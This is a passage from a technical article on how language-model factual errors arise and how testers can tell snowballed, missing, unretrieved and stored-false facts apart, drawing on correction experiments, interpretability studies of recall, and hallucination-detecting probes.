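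Later models do far better on problems like these. *GraphOmni* (2025) asked models whether two points in a network are connected, a form of the flight problem. On its hardest level, Claude 3.5 scored 97%, the small open model Qwen 3 8B 93%, o4-mini 92% and GPT-4o 91%, compared with 66% for random guessing. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results, where a model biased towards "Yes" would get nearly every flight question wrong. *HALoGEN* (2025) reused the senator and flight questions in a broader test of hallucination. A model that thinks before it answers doesn't have to commit to an answer in its first word, so testers now have to look for the first error later in the text or in the thinking.

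### Replacing the first error

The test for a snowballed error has five steps:

1. Split the reply into claims that can each be true or false, and number them in order.
2. Check the claims against a reliable source until one turns out to be false.
3. Check the remaining claims too. Ask about each later false one in a new session, using full names and an open question where possible.
4. Cut the original text at the first false claim, insert the correct fact and let the model continue. Repeat this several times with sampling.
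5. See whether the new versions are right on each point where the original went wrong.

Suppose the reply that calls the Manchester Boardwalk a 1970s punk venue and names The Clash also puts the club on the wrong street. The tester changes the opening date to the mid-1980s and has the model generate new versions of the rest. If the new versions drop the punk story and name Oasis, the claims about punk and The Clash were snowballed errors. If they still give the wrong street, that error has a separate cause.

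The answers from the new session help to interpret the result.

| Asked separately | After the correction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A snowballed error |
| Right | Wrong | Another part of the text causes the error, or the model recalls the fact unreliably |
| Wrong | Right | The correct fact helped the model recall or guess this one |
| Wrong | Wrong | A missing fact, a stored falsehood or a recall failure |

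If an error remains after the correction, the tester treats it as the new first error and repeats the procedure from there. If the new text leaves a point out, the tester can ask the model to cover it, because an omission doesn't count as a correct answer.

### When any replacement works

When a model continues a reply after a fact is inserted into it, the new continuation can contain fewer errors even if the inserted fact is false. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) and picked 111 replies in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They made two versions of each reply, one with the right fact inserted and one with a different wrong fact, and had the model continue both.

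With the right fact, the share of replies containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The continuations were about as long as the originals, so shorter replies don't explain the drop. But the different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. Among the 97 replies the model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

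Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in later errors. The original mistake may have supported a particular story, and replacing it with any other fact disrupted that story. Or the model may have invented the later errors separately, and the new text happened to contain fewer of them. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the drop because of how the replies were selected. When researchers choose texts because they contain errors, a second attempt will usually contain fewer, whatever they change.

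A tester should therefore add two comparisons to the fourth step. In one, the model continues several times from its original error, and in the other, it continues from a different false fact. The first comparison needs sampling because greedy decoding would mostly reproduce the original text. If the correct fact removes many more errors than either comparison does, the fact being true helped remove them.

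The three models also answered the original question again in a new session, and were right in only 2 of 111 cases. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the first errors came from missing knowledge and that the models weren't suppressing a truth they knew. One new answer per question is weak evidence of missing knowledge. The result also leaves open whether the later errors were snowballed, because a model can lack the first fact and still be able to recognize that the claims it writes to support its guess are false. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask about the later claims separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

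### Ten claims

Suppose a model makes ten claims per reply, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false regardless of whether the earlier claims were true. The expected number of errors per reply is then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Now suppose the chance rises to 30% after any error. The probability that no error comes before claim i is 0.95^(i−1), so the expected number of errors, adding over i from 1 to 10, is

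Σ [0.05 × 0.95^(i−1) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.95^(i−1))] ≈ 1.0.

Snowballing has doubled the number of errors, but the share of replies with at least one error is the same in both cases, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A tester can see the difference by counting the errors in each flawed reply, which average about 1.2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

Correcting the first error wouldn't remove all the later ones, because some claims would have been false anyway and a new error can start another chain. In the second case, the correction reduces later errors from about 0.59 to 0.16 per reply.

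Errors can cluster even when none of them causes another. Suppose that 90% of replies are about familiar topics, where 2% of claims are false, and 10% are about obscure topics, where 32% are false. The average is again 5%, but a claim that comes straight after a false one is false about 21% of the time, compared with 4% after a true one. This is because a false claim is more likely to come from a reply about an obscure topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be false.

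A high error rate after a mistake is weak evidence of snowballing, because the problem may simply be hard. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on long tasks with exactly one right output. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors caused this, the researchers also changed the earlier items.

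### Wrong answers placed in the prompt

Researchers can rule out a question's difficulty as the cause of an error by keeping the question the same and changing only the text before it. Simhi and colleagues did this in WACK, their test for errors on facts that the model had produced in six out of six attempts. They used ChatGPT to write 20 questions with plausible false answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H, and placed three of them, chosen at random, before each test question. The table compares the resulting error rates with those under prompts that told the model to be truthful.

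| Errors on known facts | TriviaQA: truthful prompt | TriviaQA: wrong examples | Natural Questions: truthful prompt | Natural Questions: wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

The false examples raised every model's error rate, to between 10.6% and 23.5%. Llama changed least, and on Natural Questions most of its errors occurred about as often without the false examples. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase, since these were known facts.

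Examples in a prompt normally show what kind of answer the user wants. If the examples are wrong, such as one calling hydrogen "Helium", a model may continue the pattern and get the capital of a country wrong. These errors are unrelated in content, unlike those in a chain where a false date makes a false name more plausible.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed a wrong answer to the same question in the conversation, as if the model had already given it. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% on average. With smaller open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. Models that usually solved a problem without a planted mistake were affected nearly as much as others. Most of these tasks need reasoning more than memory, so the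 drop may be a different size on closed-book questions.

A model's design can affect how much a planted error influences its answers. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which was trained on the same data but combines information from earlier text in another way. They put a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, among true ones in a short text. On longer texts about facts that both 2.8-billion-parameter models had learned, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. However, two examples at the start instructed the models to answer only from the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood.

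### Conditioning on earlier mistakes

Researchers can use long, simple tasks to study the effect of errors when a model has all the knowledge it needs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

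Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An inherited mistake therefore didn't count twice. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories without errors better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

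Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. The models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while thinking. Telling models to check their previous total worked less well, because they made mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the conversation helped, but this only suits tasks that don't need those turns.

The effect of a long history depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes models that kept a counter correctly where they failed to keep a running total, because each step of the counter only added 1. In a looser comparison, Sinha and colleagues read reports of failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but it is hard to tell which step was wrong in such tasks.

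Amit and colleagues found a similar effect where no item depends on another, so one mistake gives no logical reason for the next. In one of their tasks, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and the reverse). The researchers corrupted correct letters in the model's output or fixed wrong ones, then had the model produce the next letter again. Corrupting letters hurt the model's accuracy more than fixing them helped. The accuracy of the whole text so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

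Length also lowered accuracy on its own, but 95% of that drop came within about the first 67 letters. A tester should therefore compare continuations of similar length. The tester should also cut the text at the first error, because correcting one claim but leaving later false ones in place could hide much of the correction's benefit.

A single error doesn't always spread. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) altered the first sentence of model-written biographies to make it false and had the model write the rest. The later sentences were slightly more accurate than before. A wrong birth date is unlikely to make a model misstate someone's career, and one false sentence has much less influence than a long record of mistakes. The altered opening may also have changed how the model organised the biography. The paper concludes that the spread of errors isn't the main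 reason longer replies are less accurate.

### False facts in the thinking

Thinking can help a model recall a fact by bringing up related ones, but some of those may be false. Gekhman and colleagues looked for false ones in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. They sampled 100 replies to each question, extracted the facts from the thinking, and had a model with web search check each one. They counted thinking as clean if all its facts were true, and discarded cases with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't verify.

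| Correct final answers | All facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps probably overstate the effect. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared replies to the same question, using questions with at least ten replies containing false facts and ten with clean thinking. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate with clean thinking. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and they took slopes below 1 as evidence that false facts lower the success rate.

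But chance can also produce a slope below 1. A success rate based on as few as ten replies is imprecise, and imprecision in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens the line. The average difference within questions would be clearer evidence. Choosing only replies whose thinking stated facts raised expected accuracy to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Requiring those facts to be true added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. That gain doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model that is unsure of a subject may get both the facts and the answer wrong. Testing for a cause would require correcting the false fact and letting the thinking continue.

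When a model thinks for longer, it has more time to build support for an early error. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b began unsure, invented supporting details and grew more confident in a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The model may still have reached them after the same number of tokens, which would be the case if its thinking at high effort was about 2.7 times as long.

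*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses a better way to find where a model commits to an answer. The researchers cut a model's reasoning about a puzzle at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 16 continuations from each. Commitment to the final solution built up gradually, with a jump where the model first tried out an assumption. A tester can do the same with a factual reply. If most continuations go wrong even when the reply is cut before its first false claim, the error began earlier, perhaps with a misread question.

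### An audit of reasoning chains

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tracked individual claims through long chains of reasoning. They wrote 1,515 questions about the technical specifications of internet protocols, which made each claim easy to check, and collected five answers to each question. Chains that led to a wrong answer on an ordinary question averaged 53 claims, of which 6.7 were false. Chains that led to a correct answer averaged 37 claims, with about one false claim for every four chains.

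The researchers then edited the chains at different points. Early edits changed the rest of the reasoning more than late ones did. In chains with wrong answers, the models accepted about 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the edits led to a correct answer. In one chain, the model dropped one false claim after the correction but kept another, and its answer was still wrong. When a chain contains several false claims, those that remain after a correction may still produce the same answer, so a wrong answer after the correction doesn't prove that the corrected error was harmless.

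The audit also lets us compare errors that the researchers planted with errors that the model made itself. Some questions contained about three false statements. The table covers the chains where these questions led to wrong answers.

| What the model did with the error | Planted in the question | The model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it | 26% | 56% |
| Corrected it | 29% | 34% |
| Rejected it | 45% | 10% |

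The model rejected planted errors far more often than its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two kinds of error involved different claims and the researchers had selected chains that ended badly. But it suggests that experiments with planted errors can underestimate how strongly a model tends to keep its own. A false statement may also be harder for the model to detect when it fits what the model has already written.

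Nam and colleagues found that the effect of an error's source varied with the task. On coding problems, a wrong solution did more damage when the user suggested it than when it appeared as the model's earlier reply. On controversial questions, the models changed their position more often to agree with their supposed earlier reply than with the user. Training on planted mistakes made small models better at ignoring them, but didn't reliably help the models correct their own. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are harder to correct because the model may not be able to solve the question in the first place.

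A tester can make a planted error more realistic by using one the model makes itself. If the tester asks the model the same question many times, some replies will contain the false opening date for the Boardwalk and others the true one. The tester can put the false date into a reply that had it right and the true date into one that had it wrong, then have the model continue both. The question is equally hard in both cases. If the model names The Clash after the false date and Oasis after the true one, the false date very likely causes the later error.

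## What happens inside the model when a fact is known, unretrieved or missing

If no wording, passage or clarification brings out "Oasis", the model may lack the fact, or the behavioural tests may have failed to reach it. Researchers with access to the model's hidden states can examine how it arrived at "The Clash" instead. They understand fairly well how a model recalls a fact correctly, and they compare wrong answers with that process.

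### The path of a correct answer

Each layer of a model has a feed-forward network as well as attention. The network processes each token separately and adds information stored in its parameters to the token's hidden state.

Suppose a model completes "Oasis played their first gig at the" with "Boardwalk". Oasis is the subject, the words about a first gig express the relation, and the Boardwalk is the attribute the model has to recall. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this kind of recall through three steps:

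1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add many attributes to the hidden state of the subject's last token. For Oasis, these might include Manchester, Gallagher and guitars.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the middle and upper layers, attention carries the attribute that fits the relation from the subject to the last token, and the model predicts it.

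"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports experiments on GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, using about 1,200 statements per model that it completed correctly. The experiments traced where information moves by stopping the last token from attending to the subject in several neighbouring layers, with everything else left intact. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

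To see what a hidden state contains, the researchers converted it into token probabilities, which the model normally does only at its last layer. The hidden state for "Iron Man" gave high probabilities to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks in GPT-2, this share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

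For the third step, they looked at what attention added to the last token. In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, at least one layer's addition had the final answer as its top token. Blocking the subject cut this to 30.2%. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention selects one attribute from many rather than just passing on the strongest.

Converting hidden states into tokens is approximate, especially in early layers. Blocking attention shows where information travels, but it misses information that has already reached other tokens, so the researchers blocked several layers at once. An older method, causal tracing, shows where the information is located. It corrupts the subject's tokens, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which brings back the right answer.

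This path could also explain the reversal curse. If training stored the Boardwalk as an attribute of Oasis but did not store Oasis as an attribute of the Boardwalk, the early layers could not supply the band when a question names only the club.

### Early and late failures

Errors could start at either end of this path. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for both kinds in three models. They used fill-in-the-blank statements with a single right answer and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

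In one study, researchers took each wrong answer and converted the output of the feed-forward networks at the subject's last token into a ranking of all tokens. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, and called this a late failure. Otherwise, they concluded that the model had retrieved too little about the subject, and called this an early failure.

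| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Early failures, share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Late failures, share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The 1% rule is too loose to justify treating early failures as missing facts and late ones as unretrieved facts. Llama-2 has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so an answer passes if it ranks in the top 320 at any layer. If its ranks were random and independent across layers, it would pass more than a quarter of the time (1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but an answer can also rank highly just because it is related to the subject. "France" may rank highly for a painter who worked in Paris, even if the model never learned where he was born.

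A second experiment gives better evidence that the two groups differ. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens, kept the noise that moved the model towards the right answer, and swapped the outputs of individual components between runs. Feed-forward networks in the lower layers had the largest effect on early failures, and attention in the upper layers had the largest effect on late ones.

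Noise also made the models prefer the right answer far more often in late failures (about 55% of noise samples, averaged over the three models) than in early ones (14%). Facts that a model almost recalls, or can recall when the question is reworded, should behave like this. The models' uncertainty didn't separate the groups as expected. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain in early failures, but their figures show slightly lower entropy there (4.54 against 4.76), which indicates more certainty.

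### Errors that depend on the subject

A wrong answer can be closely connected with the subject. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but made his career in Chicago, so a model may say that he was born in Chicago. For an unknown person, a model may pick a city that has no connection with the name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call these associated and unassociated hallucinations. (Their example of a true answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, so the example is itself an associated error.)

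The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, with one template for each, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They used greedy decoding and compared the answers with Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they then stopped the model from attending to the subject's tokens and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. With P as the probabilities before the block and Q as those after it, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

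JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / M(x)], where M = (P + Q) / 2.

The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. If a model gives Chicago 90% and Honolulu 10%, and the block reverses these figures, the divergence is about 0.53, so the answer depended heavily on the subject. If the block only changes the probabilities of two names from 60% and 40% to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.007.

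An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Total | 12,293 | 12,293 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. These shares probably understate how often errors draw on the subject, because the threshold is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers fall below that average, so an error can depend on the subject as much as they do and still count as unassociated.

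Cheang and colleagues then compared the three groups along the recall path. The results for Mistral were similar to these.

| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's hidden state, relative to correct answers | 1 | About 1 | About 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
| Flow of information from the subject to the last token | Strong | Strong | Weak |
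| Average similarity between last-token hidden states at layer 25 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | Low | Low | High |
| Share of answers about the least-viewed people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most-viewed people | 52% | 14% | 34% |

A hidden state is a vector, and its length tends to be greater for names that are common in training. The 5% gap is small but appeared in nearly all layers. The third row gives cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. All groups started at about 0.9 because the prompts share their wording. As the model added information about each person, the hidden states for correct answers became less similar to one another, and so did those for associated errors. The hidden states for unassociated errors received less of this information and stayed more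 similar. For these errors, the model also spread its probabilities over many possible names.

The researchers sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention, which guarantees part of this result. They acknowledge that a difference in attention was to be expected. They also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and the last token, and treat this as an independent check, but it isn't fully independent because information about the subject reaches the answer mainly through the same attention. Page views are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to label the errors.

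Among the most-viewed people, 14 of every 48 errors (29%) were associated, compared with about 1% among the least-viewed. A larger share of errors about popular subjects therefore look like correct recall, although most are still unassociated.

### What the probes detect

If a probe on hidden states detects only whether the model is recalling something about the subject, it should miss associated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and held back 200 of each for testing. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA, including those of two measures that don't use hidden states or attention.

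| Measure | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last-token probe did almost as well on Mistral, scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Comparing several sampled answers to the same question also worked less well on associated errors, scoring 0.62 on LLaMA, against 0.84 on unassociated ones.

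Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a probe detects whether an answer is true, since it may be detecting whether the person is famous.

The mix of errors in a test set can hide the problem. A detector's AUROC on a mixed set is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. If one probe scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, a set with LLaMA's proportions would give 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89. A developer who saw only the 0.89 might trust the probe on questions about celebrities, where it does worst. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the two kinds separately. Training models to refuse also worked much better for unassociated errors.

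### A signal for familiar names

Models also carry a more specific signal of whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each direction d is called a feature, its coefficient a measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most coefficients are zero for any given token, so researchers can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

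The main tests used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, leaving out the rest. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

score for known names = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

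For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the highest-ranked, so that a feature for famous athletes alone wouldn't qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were also more active and the known-name features less active.

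To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers increased them artificially. With the unknown-name feature increased, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer almost all of 100 sampled questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers changed the model's parameters so that no component could produce this feature, refusals became much rarer. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

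The features also affect recall. Increasing the unknown-name feature made later layers attend less to the name, even when the model knew it, and increasing the known-name feature made them attend more. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore extract less of what it has stored about it. That could leave a stored fact unretrieved, though the experiments didn't test this.

The artificial increases were large, about twice the length of a typical hidden state in those layers, so they show what the features can do more clearly than what they usually do. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are rough. A model can correctly guess two facts about a city, or know a player well but not the particular facts in the test.

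They also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse to answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best one separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That feature is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The Anthropic researchers used a simplified copy of the model to map which features strengthen or weaken one another on a given prompt. They then changed those features in the original model to check the map.

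Given a plain sentence to continue, Haiku wrote that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays pickleball. Asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology, stating that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so refusal is the default in a chat.

The model answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activated features for known names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random. When they suppressed the known-answer features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

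The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When it was asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and went ahead without having the answer.

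This explains why the model didn't refuse to answer, but not whether the fact was missing or unretrieved. Karpathy's papers include "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions". If the model gives that title when the question is worded differently, the fact was stored but not retrieved the first time.

This explanation of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers say their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. The case shows that a familiar name can cause a hallucination, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

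### Evidence in the question and in the answer

Probes used to detect wrong answers can draw on different evidence. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four question sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The probes mainly read hidden states at the answer, after the model had written it.

The researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question and ran the probe again. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped between right and wrong, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "South Carolina" and "capital", and the key word of the answer is "Columbia".

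Two further tests supported this division. The first replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with that of another question, which should make the answer wrong. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases. The second test deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

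Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that the probe relies on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't. Those patterns needn't involve memory of the fact. For instance, a probe might learn that some names are common guesses and usually wrong.

These two pathways describe the evidence a probe uses, not how the model found its answer. The labels also depend on whether the probe's verdict changes, so a tiny disturbance can flip a verdict with 51% confidence, while a large one may leave a verdict with 95% confidence unchanged. An answer-anchored label is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing.

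The division still helps detect wrong answers. A second probe distinguished the two kinds of case with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. Luo and colleagues used this probe to adjust how strongly the answer attended to the question while the detector ran. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC for wrong answers from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

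### Truth or only recall?

Researchers disagree about whether these signals represent truth. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) supports the view that they do. It compares how a model's hidden states change when the same question is followed by a correct answer and by a false one, and reports that these changes carry rich information about truthfulness. The subject's fame can't explain the difference, because the question is the same both times. But a model that recalls "Honolulu" for Obama's birthplace will assign "Chicago" a lower probability, so the difference could still come from recall.

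Cheang and colleagues took the opposite side in October 2025. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, concluded that hidden states encode patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The version published in July 2026 is titled *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, with a subtitle stating that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

The cautious wording fits the data better. The last-token probe's AUROC for associated errors is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so LLaMA's hidden states contain some signal that distinguishes many correct answers from associated errors. That signal may represent truth, or it may reflect slightly stronger recall of true facts than of false associations.

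The design of a test also affects which side it seems to support. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, using hidden states from before the model answered. The probe in *Inside-Out* compared candidate answers to the same question, and could score the correct one higher even when the model almost never produced it. Both results can hold, because a probe may score Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace even if the hidden states don't reliably show which people's birthplaces the model will get wrong.

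A sharper test would compare associated errors with correct answers matched for how strongly they depend on the subject, how popular the subject is and how certain the model is. If a probe could still tell them apart on new questions, recall strength would be an unlikely explanation. If its AUROC fell to 0.5, or chance, the signal in the earlier tests was probably recall strength.

### Knowing the person but not the fact

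An associated error can occur when a fact is missing as well as when it is unretrieved. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a footballer, none of which names his mother. Asked for her name, it may give his wife's. The subject's hidden state is strong, information flows as usual and the answer comes from real knowledge about him, but the fact is missing. The same internal pattern would appear if the model had stored the mother's name but a stronger association with the wife's name had overridden it.

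Kim and colleagues suggest that associations with the prompt can also produce semantic illusions, which are errors that a model corrects when asked in another way. Some associated errors are probably semantic illusions, but Cheang and colleagues' labels can't show how many, because each label is based on one greedy answer to one template.

An unassociated error also doesn't prove that a fact is missing. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall rare facts that it had stored. This may be partly because rare names produce a weak response inside the model, although nobody has shown that Gemini's hidden states behave like LLaMA's.

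The table lists what a tester would expect for each cause, based on the recall path. Few experiments have compared these causes directly, so the middle column is mostly inference.

| Cause | What the hidden states would probably show | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact about an obscure subject | Weak response to the name, little flow from it, high entropy | A stored fact that the name fails to bring up |
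| Missing fact about a familiar subject | Normal recall of a related but wrong attribute | An unretrieved fact or a stored falsehood |
| Unretrieved fact about a familiar subject | The right answer ranks high at the subject, then loses to another | A missing fact whose answer is a related word |
| Stored falsehood | Normal recall of the false attribute | A correct answer |
| Misread question | Normal recall about the wrong subject | A correct answer to another question |
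| Snowballed error | Strong flow from the earlier false sentence | An error the model would have made anyway |

The answer "The Clash" could fit almost any row. If the model takes the Boardwalk to be the Sheffield club, the early layers may add Sheffield's music history to the name, and attention may then select The Clash exactly as it would for a correct answer. The hidden states would look normal because the model has recalled a true fact, but about the wrong place.

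A tester could narrow the possibilities by combining the two kinds of evidence, starting with the paraphrase and Wikipedia-passage tests on LLaMA's 1,406 associated errors. If the model answers correctly in either test, the fact was probably unretrieved, unless the model guessed or the prompt hinted at the answer. For the remaining errors, the tester could check how high the right answer ranks in the subject's hidden state and compare that with its rank for similar people to whom the answer doesn't apply. If "Honolulu" ranks no higher for Obama than for American politicians born elsewhere, its rank isn't evidence that the model has stored his birthplace.

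## Training a detector that names the cause

The behavioural tests need dozens of attempts for each wrong answer. A detector that reads hidden states needs only one pass through the model, so a developer could run it on every reply. Most hallucination detectors only predict whether an answer is wrong. A few studies have tried to separate errors on known facts from errors on missing ones, with moderate success. No published detector seems to be trained on all four causes.

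### Building a probe

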